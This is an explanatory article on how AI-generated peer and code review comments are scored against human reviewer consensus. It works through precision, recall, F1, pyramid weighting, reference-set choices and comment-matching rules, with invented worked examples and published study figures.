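# Scoring AI-written feedback against the consensus of several human reviewers

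## Scoring written feedback that has no answer key

Consensus scoring grades written feedback from an AI system, such as a review of a scientific paper or of a change to a computer program. The evaluator breaks the AI's review into separate comments, gathers the comments that human reviewers wrote about the same work, and counts how many of the AI's comments make a point that at least two of those humans raised independently. The evaluator uses the counts to calculate precision, recall and F1, which are measures from information retrieval, the study of search engines.

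Most research on such scores concerns scientific peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few experts, often three, who each write a separate report on its problems. The second main case is code review, in which a programmer proposes a change to shared code (a "pull request") and colleagues comment on it before it is added.

### The missing answer key

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues point out in *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a comparison of AI code-review tools, that a review comment has no equivalent of the solutions to an arithmetic exam or the hidden tests used to check a program. The comment's value depends partly on whether the recipient already knew of the problem and whether fixing it is a priority for the project.

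When experts try to write an answer key by listing every real problem in a piece of work, the list includes only the problems found so far, and further review keeps adding to it. In the data that Zhang and colleagues report, experts reviewed the same 50 pull requests several times. Each independent pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign that new issues were running out.

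One good review can't serve as the answer key for another, because two competent reviews of the same paper may have little in common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the published reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, criticism by criticism. On average, one human reviewer had raised only 25.8% of another's criticisms. Reviewers agreed more about which parts of a paper to criticize, with 43.8% of one reviewer's criticisms matched by another's about the same part.

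Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, ran a similar comparison on a much larger scale, using a language model to list and group the problems raised in almost 300,000 reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Two reviews of the same paper shared 12.0% of their problems in the 2026 round and 21.3% in the 2027 round, as a share of the shorter list. These percentages are uncertain. On one test sample, the overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8% depending on the model used, and more than half of the latest rise is associated with reviews that a detector flagged as machine-written or machine-edited. But even in 2027, when reviews averaged about 7.3 problems each, a third review added an average of 5.46 that the first two had not mentioned.

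### Comparing words or verdicts

Older evaluations mostly compared wording. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, gives the share of the words and short word sequences in a generated text that also occur in a human reference text. ROUGE, a similar measure, counts shared words and the longest matching sequence. Both take little compute and give repeatable scores, but those scores can easily be misleading for review comments.

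Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches*, collected 5,164 comments from four code-review tools. Three graders marked each comment from 1 to 5 by how well it agreed with a human reviewer's comment on the same code. One human comment read "We don't need super here". A tool wrote "Unnecessary call to super", which makes the same objection, and the graders gave it a 4, but its BLEU score was only 17.53 out of 100. Another human comment was the single word "swallow?", shorthand for code that catches an error and silently ignores it. A tool wrote "stringbuilder?", which is unrelated, and the graders gave it a 1. Its BLEU score was 70.71 because both comments consist of one word and a question mark, and the question marks match.

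Over the whole collection, the rank correlation with the human grades was 0.22 for BLEU and 0.25 for ROUGE, which both measure word overlap. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. About 90% of the comments got the lowest grade, which leaves little variation for any measure to detect. Even so, these are poor results on an easy task, because the graders judged only whether a comment agreed with the reference, not whether it was right about the code. When Jiang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare each comment with its reference by meaning, the correlation rose to 0.47.

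Word overlap is also a poor measure of agreement between reviews of papers. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) points out that statements can share most of their words and mean the opposite, as when one review calls the experiments convincing and another calls them unconvincing. Differences in style are another problem. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT's reviews of ICLR papers referred to a numbered section 42 times on average, while human reviews did so 0.2 times. Texts that differ this much in style will share few phrases even where they agree, which is one reason *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) gives for avoiding BLEU and ROUGE altogether.

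Another shortcut is to ignore the comments and check whether the AI recommended accepting and rejecting the same papers as the humans, but human verdicts are an unreliable standard. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the first had accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. For 24 papers in 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

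A steadier verdict would not help much, because it carries so little information about the comments. Two reviewers can both reject a paper, one because the main result is an artefact and the other because the figures are hard to read. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found this gap in models that compare two answers to a question, write a critique and name the better answer. In 20–30% of the cases where such a model named the right answer, its critique was flawed. With only two answers to choose from, a model can be right by luck. (Wang and colleagues called a critique flawed when it was too unlike a human's critique, so the figure itself rests on matching.)

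### From text to score

The remaining option is to compare the points that the reviews make. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes an early version of this method from 2023. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the key comments from each review, matched them by meaning and reported the overlap as a "hit rate". Later versions differ in detail but follow the same four steps: splitting the reviews into comments, building a reference set, deciding which comments match, and counting the matches.

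A comment here means one self-contained criticism, question or suggestion. Kim and colleagues separated human comments by hand, following the bullet points and the "First" and "Second" that reviewers tend to use, and got 8.8 from the average review. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model GPT-4.1 to separate the comments and skip pure praise. Models do this fairly well. Gusev's model extracted something from 96.7% of 1,930 criticisms that humans had already separated. How finely the comments are split still matters, because every later number is a count of comments, and "the paper needs more baselines and a larger dataset" can count as one comment or two.

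Without an answer key, AI-written feedback can be scored against a reference set of human comments. *EGTR-Review* (2026) draws this set from every review of a paper, because different reviewers attend to different issues and no single review can be the standard. Mun and colleagues include only consensus comments, which are points that at least two reviewers of the same work raised, and treat agreement between reviewers as a sign that a point is important.

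The next step is to decide whether each pair of model and human comments matches, meaning that both make the same point about the same part of the work. A shared topic is not enough. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one reviewer objects that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another objects to its colour scheme, so their comments do not match even though both are about Figure 2. The number of pairs grows quickly (65,704 in that study), so a language model, called the judge model, usually reads and classifies each pair.

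Then comes the counting:

- Precision = the model's comments that match a reference comment ÷ all the model's comments
- Recall = the reference comments that the model's comments match ÷ all the reference comments
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When the reference set consists of consensus comments, precision and recall become consensus precision and consensus recall. Either is easy to raise on its own. Zhang and colleagues write that "pure precision rewards silence while pure recall rewards verbosity". F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower score than an ordinary average does, so a model needs both to be high to get a high F1.

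### Two models review one paper

Suppose three reviewers, R1, R2 and R3, read a paper about a new machine-learning method and raise four issues between them. R1 and R2 object that the paper leaves out a baseline, an established method to compare the new one with. R1 and R3 complain about undefined notation. Only R2 says the dataset is small. Only R3 notices that some of the test examples also appear in the training data, a data leak that invalidates the main result.

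Model A reviews the paper in two comments. Model B makes eight.

| Comment | Human reviewers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing baseline | R1, R2 | yes | yes |
| Undefined notation | R1, R3 | yes | yes |
| Small dataset | R2 | no | yes |
| Data leak that invalidates the main result | R3 | no | yes |
| Two new points, both correct | none | no | yes |
| One new point, correct but trivial | none | no | yes |
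| One new point, wrong | none | no | yes |

Only the comments about the baseline and the notation came from two reviewers, so the consensus reference set holds two comments. Both of A's comments match, and together they cover the set, so A has a precision of 2/2 = 1, a recall of 2/2 = 1 and an F1 of 1, the maximum. B also covers the set, so its recall is 1, but only two of its eight comments match, so its precision is 2/8 = 0.25. Its F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4, lower than the ordinary average of its precision and recall, which is 0.625.

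This measure gives A's review a perfect score and B's a poor one, but only B found the leak. An author who had only A's review would add the baseline, define the notation and still publish a wrong result. Six comments lower B's precision, and they all count against it equally even though five are correct.

A's review has the advantage of being short. B's eight comments take longer to read, and one is mistaken and another is a waste of time. Real models can write far more comments than B. In tests by Mun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 averaged 20.72 comments per paper, against 5.66 for a human reviewer. A short review that focused on the important problems would be valuable, but A's misses the most important one and still scores 1. A high consensus score may therefore reflect good judgement about what matters, or only a habit of keeping to points that several people would have noticed without help.

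With a wider reference set, B would get credit for the leak, but the problem with B's new points would remain. *MARG* (2024), which compared AI comments with those in real reviews of 30 papers, treats the overlap as a lower bound on the share of good comments, because real reviewers do not find every reasonable criticism. Even that is slightly generous to the method, because human reviewers also make unreasonable criticisms, and a model that repeats one gets a match for it.

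### Who relies on the scores

Kim and colleagues report that the AAAI-26 conference ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. Developers use match scores to compare such systems. In *TreeReview*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a system that breaks reviewing into a tree of smaller questions. They compared its comments with the major comments in human reviews, using a benchmark of 80 conference papers. Mun and colleagues used consensus scores to compare their own small model with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

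Companies that sell code review tools have a financial interest in benchmark results. Zhang and colleagues observe that every vendor that publishes a benchmark comes first on its own. Their benchmark, *CodeReviewBench*, ranks tools from companies that employ two of the researchers. It scores tools both against 136 issues that experts labelled in 50 pull requests and against what developers went on to fix.

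Which model looks best to a buyer can also depend on the metric. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested seven models on code review. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest precision (0.625), with a recall of 0.455. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked fifth on precision (0.579) but first on recall (0.630) and F1 (0.551).

Some developers go further and train on the score. A generative reward model is a language model that critiques other models' answers and judges which is better, and developers use its judgements to train those models. Wang and colleagues give the reward model a bonus, on top of the reward for naming the right answer, when the F1 between its critique and a human's exceeds 0.5. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute an F1 over the key points that a good critique should cover, which are listed by a second model trained on human critiques. Both methods combine precision and recall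 in the same way, but neither uses the consensus of a panel of peer reviewers as its reference. If the threshold of 0.5 applied to the invented paper, Model A's review would earn the bonus, but Model B's, at 0.4, would not.

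## When several reviewers agree: building the human reference

In the invented example, Model A got a perfect score because the evaluator chose a consensus reference set. With other reference sets, the two models tie or B wins easily.

### The same two reviews, scored five ways

A single reviewer's comments are the easiest reference set to collect, but the score then depends on which reviewer is chosen. R1 complained about the missing baseline and the notation. Model A made the same two complaints, so its F1 against R1 is 1. R2 and R3 each raised one point that A lacks, and against either of them A's F1 is only 0.5.

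An evaluator can remove that luck by taking the union of the reviews, which includes every distinct comment from every reviewer. Both of A's comments still match, so its precision stays at 1. But A missed the small dataset and the data leak, so its recall falls to 2/4 = 0.5. B covers all four human points, so its recall is 1, and four of its eight comments match, so its precision is 0.5. Both models have an F1 of 0.67.

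The consensus rule that Mun and colleagues follow leaves out the dataset and the leak, so A returns to 1 and B to 0.4.

The reference can also include comments written by AI. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, pools every comment that a judge model finds correct, whether a human or an AI system wrote it. In the example, that pool would hold the four human points and B's three correct new ones.

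| Reference set | Comments in it | Model A: precision, recall, F1 | Model B: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 2 | 1, 1, **1** | 0.25, 1, **0.40** |
| R2 alone, or R3 alone | 2 | 0.5, 0.5, **0.50** | 0.25, 1, **0.40** |
| Union of all three | 4 | 1, 0.5, **0.67** | 0.5, 1, **0.67** |
| Consensus (at least two) | 2 | 1, 1, **1** | 0.25, 1, **0.40** |
| Pool of correct human and AI comments | 7 | 1, 0.29, **0.44** | 0.88, 1, **0.93** |

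The tie against the union comes from opposite faults: A left out points that humans made, and B added points that no human made.

### Weighting each point by the number of people who made it

Under a consensus rule, a point from one reviewer counts for nothing, and a point from all three counts no more than a point from two. The Pyramid method uses weights instead. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, designed it for summaries of news articles, where evaluators had a similar problem because people who summarize the same articles choose different facts. The main evaluation campaign of the time, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), nevertheless scored each summary against a single human one. The results were erratic, with some human summaries scoring as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries as high as 0.5.

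To build a pyramid, several people each summarize the same articles in 100 words. An annotator then looks for pieces of information, none longer than a clause, that recur across the summaries, even if the wording differs. The weight of each piece is the number of summaries that contain it. For one set of articles about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, all four summaries mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, so that fact has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that date has a weight of 3. The method is called a pyramid because few facts appear in every summary and many appear in only one.

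The score of a new summary is a ratio:

- Pyramid score = total weight of the summary's facts ÷ the highest total weight possible with that number of facts

Suppose a pyramid has two facts of weight 4 and four of weight 3. A four-fact summary scores highest if it includes both facts of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, for a total of 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. Six different summaries do this and all score 1, so people who choose different facts can do equally well. A summary with one fact of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one that no human included has a total of 10 and scores 10/14 = 0.71.

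For the invented paper, the baseline and notation comments would each have a weight of 2, and the dataset and leak comments would each have a weight of 1. The leak still counts, but half as much as the undefined notation. Model A then covers 4 of the 6 units of weight, a little better than the 2 of 4 comments it covers in the plain union.

Both models would get a pyramid score of 1. A's two comments are the two with the highest weights, and B's eight include everything in the pyramid, so no other eight could do better. B's extra comments don't lower its score. This hardly matters for summaries with a word limit, because each useless fact takes the place of a useful one. Reviews usually have room for more comments, so an evaluator who adopts the weights still needs some measure of precision. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes one option, which is to ignore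 the weights and calculate ordinary precision and recall against all the facts. This uses the union again, and the paper points out that it loses the information about importance.

Nenkova and Passonneau also tested how many people a pyramid needs. They collected ten summaries for each of three sets of articles, treated scores from nine-person pyramids as the standard, and counted how often smaller pyramids misjudged a pair of summaries, either by missing a real difference or by finding a false one. The error rate was 35% with one person, 18% with three and 10% with five. Complete reversals, where the worse summary clearly beat the better one, occurred 8% of the time with one person, 1% with three and never with four. Even with three people, the score for a single summary can be far off. One summary of articles about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a particular three-person pyramid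 and 0.52 against the nine-person one. Nenkova and Passonneau recommend using four or five people, which is more reviewers than most papers get.

### Pooling what humans and AI systems find

A flaw can enter Phan and colleagues' "consensus ground truth" even if only one reviewer raised it. Their judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, first reads the human and AI reviews of a paper together, lists the separate flaws and merges duplicates. It then checks each flaw against the paper and discards any it finds mistaken or unreasonable. It labels each remaining flaw critical if fixing it would take new experiments, a repaired proof or different claims, and minor if rewriting would be enough. A reviewer's recall is the share of these flaws that the reviewer raised, calculated separately for critical and minor ones.

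This is attractive because the data leak would count as a critical flaw no matter how many reviewers noticed it, and a model would get credit for correct points that every human reviewer missed.

Reviewer2, an AI system that writes questions about a paper and then answers them, had the highest recall across 1,000 papers from three machine-learning conferences. It raised 59.1% of the critical flaws, while the human reviewers raised 34.3%. Phan and colleagues suggest that such systems can find problems that humans overlook under time pressure.

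Recall is hard to interpret when a reviewer's own findings are part of the pool. For one ICLR 2025 paper, four human reviewers together raised 14 valid flaws and Reviewer2 raised another 14, with no overlap, so each side had a recall of one half. If Reviewer2 had raised 28 valid flaws instead, the pool would have grown from 28 to 42 and the humans' recall would have dropped to a third, even though their reviews were the same. When two reviewers rarely overlap, this kind of recall mostly measures which of them raised more valid flaws.

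The pool also depends on one judge model. When Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring on 250 papers with a second judge, Reviewer2's critical recall fell from 0.613 to 0.510, though it was still higher than the other AI systems'. Their report that no reviewer, human or AI, invented a critical flaw calls for more caution. The judge was told to label severity only for valid flaws, so invented flaws may never have received a severity label.

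Once AI comments enter the pool, repetition also becomes poor evidence of importance. Several systems may make the same point only because they work alike. Nenkova and colleagues raised this objection to evaluations of question-answering systems in which annotators collected the key facts mainly from the systems' own answers. PRISM avoids the problem by not counting repetitions, but it then relies entirely on the judge model to estimate importance.

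### Why agreement might indicate importance

The argument for a human consensus set has three premises:

1. The reviewers read the same work and write their reports without seeing each other's.
2. A reviewer is more likely to report a problem if it matters.
3. Reviewers are about equally able to notice each problem.

If all three hold, a problem several reviewers report will, on average, matter more than a problem only one reports. Agreement also offers some protection against bad comments, because two reviewers are less likely to make the same odd mistake than one is to make it.

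Nenkova and colleagues state the third premise openly for summaries, saying that their weights assume the writers are "equally capable, and good at the summarization task". This assumption is reasonable for news articles because every fact a writer could include is in the article, and the word limit forces everyone to leave most of them out. Differences between summaries therefore mainly reflect choices about what matters.

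Some evidence also suggests that pyramid scores track quality. At DUC 2005, two judges rated how well summaries from 25 systems answered a request for information. A recall-like version of the pyramid score correlated with their ratings at 0.81 and 0.90. But a version of ROUGE that counts shared word pairs did about as well, at 0.92 and 0.88, so the result doesn't show that pyramid scores work because they count how many people made each point.

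The premises are weaker for reviews. A data leak is not a sentence in the paper that every reader sees. Someone has to work it out, perhaps by comparing an appendix with what they know about a dataset, and the chance of success depends on their expertise and the time they have. The probability that a reviewer reports a flaw is therefore a product of two others:

- Probability of reporting = probability of noticing × probability of reporting it once noticed

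A problem's importance mainly affects whether reviewers who notice it report it. Suppose nine in ten reviewers would notice the undefined notation, but only a little over half of those would mention it. Any given reviewer then has about a 0.5 probability of reporting it. Suppose also that only one in five would notice the leak, and that all of those would report it, so the probability for the leak is 0.2. The trivial problem would then get more reports than the fatal one, even though every reviewer has sensible priorities.

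Reviewers' independence is also less certain than it used to be. Phan and colleagues cite estimates that 17–21% of reviews at recent leading machine-learning conferences involved help from a language model. Two reviewers who consult the same chatbot can make the same point without each having found it independently.

### What a two-of-three rule does to hard flaws

If each of three independent reviewers reports a flaw with probability *p*, the chances that it enters each reference set are:

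- Union: 1 − (1 − *p*)³
- Consensus: 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

The consensus formula adds the chance that exactly two reviewers report the flaw to the chance that all three do.

| Chance that one reviewer reports the flaw | Chance of entering the union | Chance of entering the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 2.8% |

Each reviewer is 2.5 times as likely to report the notation (0.5) as the leak (0.2). The notation is only 1.8 times as likely as the leak to enter the union, but 4.8 times as likely to enter the consensus. A consensus rule therefore amplifies differences in how often reviewers report each flaw. This is useful if they report one flaw more often because it is more important, but harmful if it is just easier to see.

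The consensus is even less likely to include a flaw that takes a specialist to find. Suppose one reviewer knows the dataset well and would report the leak with a probability of 0.9, while the other two would each report it with a probability of 0.05. The average is 0.33. If all three reviewers had that probability, the leak would enter the consensus about 26% of the time, but with one specialist and two generalists the chance is 8.8%. The union of the three reviews would include it 91% of the time. Editors often choose reviewers with different expertise so that they will catch different problems, and the better that works, the less the reviewers will agree.

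More reviewers would help the consensus capture flaws that each reviewer often misses. If two reports are still required, a flaw that each reviewer has a 20% chance of reporting enters the consensus 26% of the time with five reviewers, compared with 10.4% with three. But two out of five is a weaker test of agreement than two out of three.

Reviewers can also agree out of habit. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted the weaknesses named by human reviewers and three language models into 14 themes. Complaints about weak comparison with baselines were particularly common in the models' reviews. Such a complaint suits almost any paper with experiments. If two humans make it out of habit, it becomes a consensus comment, and a model that makes it about every paper gets a match without having found anything. Model A's comment about the missing baseline could have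 come about this way.

Comments on writing show how the same bias can lower a model's score. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), every model tested was 5.3 to 11.8 percentage points less likely than human reviewers to criticize the writing. Any reader can spot a confusing paragraph, so several reviewers are probably more likely to raise the same writing problem than one that takes expert knowledge to notice. A model that skips writing problems would lose consensus recall, even though PRISM classes them as minor because authors can fix them by rewriting.

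### GPT-4 and the human reviewers, 2023

The first large comparison of AI and human comments, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), contains evidence on what agreement means. It used 8,745 reviews of 3,096 published papers from 15 *Nature*-family journals and about 6,500 reviews of 1,709 ICLR submissions, including rejected ones. The researchers gave GPT-4 each paper's text and captions, but not its figures, and asked it to outline the paper's significance, reasons to accept or reject it, and possible improvements. GPT-4 could process only the first 6,500 tokens (words or parts of words), which was enough for the average ICLR paper but only about half of the average *Nature*-family paper.

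The reported hit rate is the share of one reviewer's comments that match another reviewer's. This is the same as precision when the second reviewer's comments alone are the reference set.

| Share of comments that match | *Nature* family | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's comments against one human reviewer | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| One human's comments against another human | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4's comments against the union of the human reviewers | 57.55% | 77.18% |
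| GPT-4's comments against a human review of a different paper | 0.43% | 3.91% |

GPT-4 agreed with a human reviewer slightly more often than another human did. The rate of agreement between humans for the *Nature* family is close to the 25.8% that Kim and colleagues later found. When Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's reviews with the union of the human reviewers' comments instead of one reviewer's comments, GPT-4's precision nearly doubled, even though its reviews had not changed.

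Comparisons of hit rates have to account for review length, because human reviewers tend to begin with points that others also raise. In the *Nature*-family data, GPT-4 matched 21.23% of the comments in the first quarter of a human review and 16.74% of those in the second quarter. A human who goes on to list ten small problems will therefore have a lower hit rate than one who stops early. To correct for this, Liang and colleagues counted only the first *N* comments of the human being scored, where *N* was the number of comments GPT-4 made on the same paper. The results were similar without the correction.

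The last row of the table shows a test for stock comments. Liang and colleagues shuffled GPT-4's reviews so that each was compared with a human review of a different paper, from the same journal and broad subject area or from the same year of ICLR. The hit rate fell from 39.23% to 3.91% at ICLR and from 30.85% to 0.43% in the *Nature* family. It would have stayed about the same if GPT-4 had been making remarks that suit any paper.

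The shuffle rules out purely generic feedback, but it can miss a habitual comment whose details change with the paper. For example, a model's reviews might all request another baseline, naming a suitable method each time. "Compare with method X on translation" wouldn't match a request for baselines in a review of an image recognition paper, so the shuffled hit rate would be low even though the model's reviews of both papers contained the same kind of request. A stricter test would check whether the model's reviews request baselines less often when a paper already has enough of them.

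GPT-4 and the humans also differed in what they tended to comment on, despite similar hit rates. At ICLR, GPT-4 was 10.69 times less likely than humans to comment on a paper's novelty and 7.27 times more likely to comment on the implications of the research. Humans were 6.71 times more likely to ask for ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. GPT-4 was 2.19 times more likely to ask for tests on more datasets, which takes less understanding of the method than asking for ablations.

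Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers about GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. More than half (57.4%) found it helpful or very helpful, and 65.3% said it offered a perspective, at least to some extent, that human reviewers had overlooked or underemphasized. Some complained that it was vague or lacked in-depth criticism of the method. The participants had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI than most researchers.

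### Importance or visibility?

Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely to raise a point if more humans had raised it:

| Human reviewers who raised the point | GPT-4 also raised it: *Nature* family | GPT-4 also raised it: ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11.39% | 15.39% |
| Two | 20.67% | 26.21% |
| Three or more | 31.67% | 39.33% |

They took this as a sign that GPT-4 can identify major issues. Liang's doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), still presents the result under the heading "LLM is consistent with humans on major comments".

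But the same pattern would appear if importance played no part. Suppose all flaws are equally important and one in ten is easy to see. Every reviewer, human or AI, reports an easy flaw with probability 0.4 and a hard one with probability 0.05. If three humans review each paper, most of the flaws that only one of them reports will be hard, and nearly all of those that all three report will be easy. The AI reviewer would then raise 14% of the flaws reported by only one human, 34% of those reported by two and 39% of those reported by all three. These figures are close to those in the ICLR column.

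A model with good priorities could produce the same column, so other evidence is needed. The results for rejected papers suggest that visibility is the explanation. At ICLR, GPT-4's hit rate was 30.63% for the top papers, which the conference accepted for talks, and 47.09% for rejected ones. Between humans, it was 23.54% and 43.80%, respectively. Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have "more apparent issues" that both humans and models can consistently identify. But rejected papers probably also have more serious flaws, so this evidence is not conclusive.

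GPT-4's better hit rate on the opening comments of a review would suggest that it catches the more important concerns, if reviewers put those first. Phan and colleagues tested this with a score that reaches 1 when every critical flaw comes before every minor one. Human reviews averaged 0.973, but the score is high almost by default. In a worked example, a review that alternates between minor and critical flaws, starting with a minor one, still gets 0.864. A review with only minor flaws gets 1 in any order. Even if reviewers do start with what matters most to them, they can only choose from the flaws they noticed.

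A direct test would have experts rate each flaw's severity without knowing how many reviewers raised it. If GPT-4 favoured the repeated flaws among those of equal severity, that would be the effect of visibility. Favouring the more severe flaws among those raised by the same number of humans would be evidence of good priorities. Liang and colleagues counted the reviewers but had no severity ratings. Phan and colleagues have severity labels, though from a model rather than experts, and would need to count how many humans raised each flaw.

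Until someone runs such a test, the safest interpretation of a consensus comment is that at least two people noticed the issue and thought it worth mentioning. Such a comment may well matter more than the average one, but leaving it out doesn't prove that a model has bad judgement, and the most important comment may be outside the consensus.

### Scoring a human reviewer fairly

A model's consensus score means little without a human score to compare it with. Scoring each human reviewer against the same consensus set would provide one, but it would favour the humans, because they helped to build the set. With three reviewers, a comment from R1 enters the consensus if either of the other two agrees, whereas a model's comment matches the consensus only if at least two of the three made the same point. If each human independently reports a flaw with probability 0.5, R1's comment has a 75% chance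 of counting and the model's has a 50% chance. At a probability of 0.2, the chances are 36% and 10.4%.

The remedy is to leave out the reviewer being scored. The evaluator rebuilds the consensus from the other reviewers' comments and scores both the human and the model against it. Nenkova and Passonneau did the equivalent for summaries, scoring each person's summary against a pyramid made from other people's. They had ten summaries for each set of articles, so each pyramid could draw on nine. With only three reviewers, the consensus is limited to what the remaining two agree on.

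| Reviewer | F1 against the full consensus | Consensus without this reviewer | Reviewer's F1 against it | Model A's F1 against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | empty | undefined | undefined |
| R2 | 0.5 | notation | 0 | 0.67 |
| R3 | 0.5 | baseline | 0 | 0.67 |

In the invented example, the human average falls from 0.67 to 0, and R1 has no score because R2 and R3 reported no flaws in common. Model A scores below its original 1 but now beats every human who has a score. These are extreme results from a single tiny example, and an average over many papers would be steadier, but the problem is general. With one of three reviewers left out, a flaw that each reports with a probability of 0.5 has a 25% chance of entering the consensus instead of 50%. For a flaw reported with a probability of 0.2 by each, the chance is 4% instead of 10.4%, so the reduced set leans even further towards flaws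 that are easy to see.

Liang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by comparing both GPT-4 and the human reviewer with one other human at a time, so neither had helped to write the reference. However, these pairwise comparisons can't distinguish a point that every reviewer raised from a point that only one raised.

An evaluator who wants a true consensus baseline therefore needs at least four reviewers per paper, so that three remain, or must accept an empty reference set for many papers. Dropping those papers creates a new bias, because the remaining papers are the ones on which any two reviewers are likely to agree. In the ICLR data, those were disproportionately rejected papers.

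## Deciding whether two comments make the same point

The scores in the invented example came from a table of yeses and noes, which made it look easy to tell whether Model A's comment about the baseline matched R1's. Real comments agree in some respects and differ in others, so the evaluator has to decide how much they must share to count as a match. Loosening this rule never lowers a model's precision or recall, but it raises some models' scores far more than others'.

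*MARG* includes two pairs of comments that are hard to classify. In the first, a human reviewer complains that a paper has too few baselines and names two that the authors could add. The AI's comment is a suggestion to compare "with existing methods", without naming any. In the second pair, the human objects that the datasets are too simple to be representative, and the AI's comment is a request for more datasets. The authors could address the AI's comment by adding three more simple datasets, but that would not address the human's objection.

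Comments also differ in breadth. Suppose an AI writes that "the experiments are too weak", while the human reviewers ask for a stronger baseline, a larger dataset, an ablation, a significance test and repeated runs. Depending on the matching rule, the AI's comment could match all five requests, one or none.

### Target, criticism and evidence

Kim and colleagues divide a comment into three parts. The target is the part of the paper the comment is about, such as a figure, an equation or a claim. The criticism is what the comment says is wrong with the target. The evidence is whatever supports the criticism, such as a quotation from the manuscript or a reference to another paper. In the earlier Figure 2 example, the complaints about error bars and colours share only a target. Two complaints about the error bars would also share a criticism, even if they cited different sentences from the methods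 section.

Kim and colleagues count a match when the target and the criticism are the same, whatever the evidence. This is sensible, because two people can find the same flaw by different routes. Their estimates for pairs of one human comment and one AI comment on the same paper show how much the rule matters:

| What the two comments share | Share of human–AI pairs | Match rate if the rule required only this much |
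|---|---|---|
| Nothing (different targets) | 80.1% | – |
| Target only | 14.8% | 19.9% |
| Target and criticism | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Target, criticism and evidence | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Counting two comments as a match only if they make the same criticism, rather than whenever they share a target, removes about three quarters of the matches. Requiring the same evidence would leave almost none.

The rule also affects whether AI reviewers appear well ahead of humans or nearly tied with them. If a shared target is enough, one AI reviewer covers 64.2% of a human reviewer's comments, and a second human covers 43.8%. If the criticism must also be the same, the figures are 27.1% and 25.8%. For three AI reviewers together, coverage falls from 83.0% to 46.3% under the stricter rule. The AI reviewers looked at the same parts of the papers as the humans but often found different faults there.

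### A similarity filter and a judge model

Mun and colleagues have a stricter definition. Two comments match if they contain at least one concrete point with the same:

- targeted part of the paper
- deficiency
- quality dimension, such as clarity or reproducibility
- requested action

Suppose two reviewers doubt that a result holds beyond a single dataset. One asks the authors to test a second dataset, and the other asks them to tone down the claim. These comments match under Kim and colleagues' rule, but not under this one, because the requested actions differ.

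The words "at least one" make it easier for comments that contain several points to match others. In an illustration by Mun and colleagues, one reviewer says that some notation is not properly defined. A second complains, in a single comment, about inconsistent notation and a missing definition of the model error. A third asks how the authors evaluate the model error. The second comment overlaps with each of the others, but those two don't overlap with each other. An evaluator who merged all matching comments into one consensus point would combine two separate problems, unless they split the second comment first.

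To apply the definition to thousands of pairs, Mun and colleagues first discard those unlikely to match. A program converts each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates each pair's cosine similarity, which is higher when the meanings are closer. To choose a cut-off, the researchers sampled 20 human–human pairs and 20 human–model pairs from each of seven similarity ranges. Three annotators with research experience labelled each sampled pair, and the majority decided.

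| Cosine similarity | Human–human pairs that match | Human–model pairs that match |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.35–0.45 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.45–0.55 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.55–0.65 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.65 or more | 75% | 65% |

Mun and colleagues dropped every similarity range in which fewer than 10% of the pairs matched, which put the cut-off at 0.55 for human–human pairs and 0.45 for human–model pairs. The filter probably loses some true matches, because one of the 20 human–model pairs just below the cut-off was a match and low-similarity pairs are far more common than high-similarity ones. If 5% of the pairs between 0.35 and 0.45 matched, and that range held as many pairs as the one above it, the filter would lose about a sixth of all true matches.

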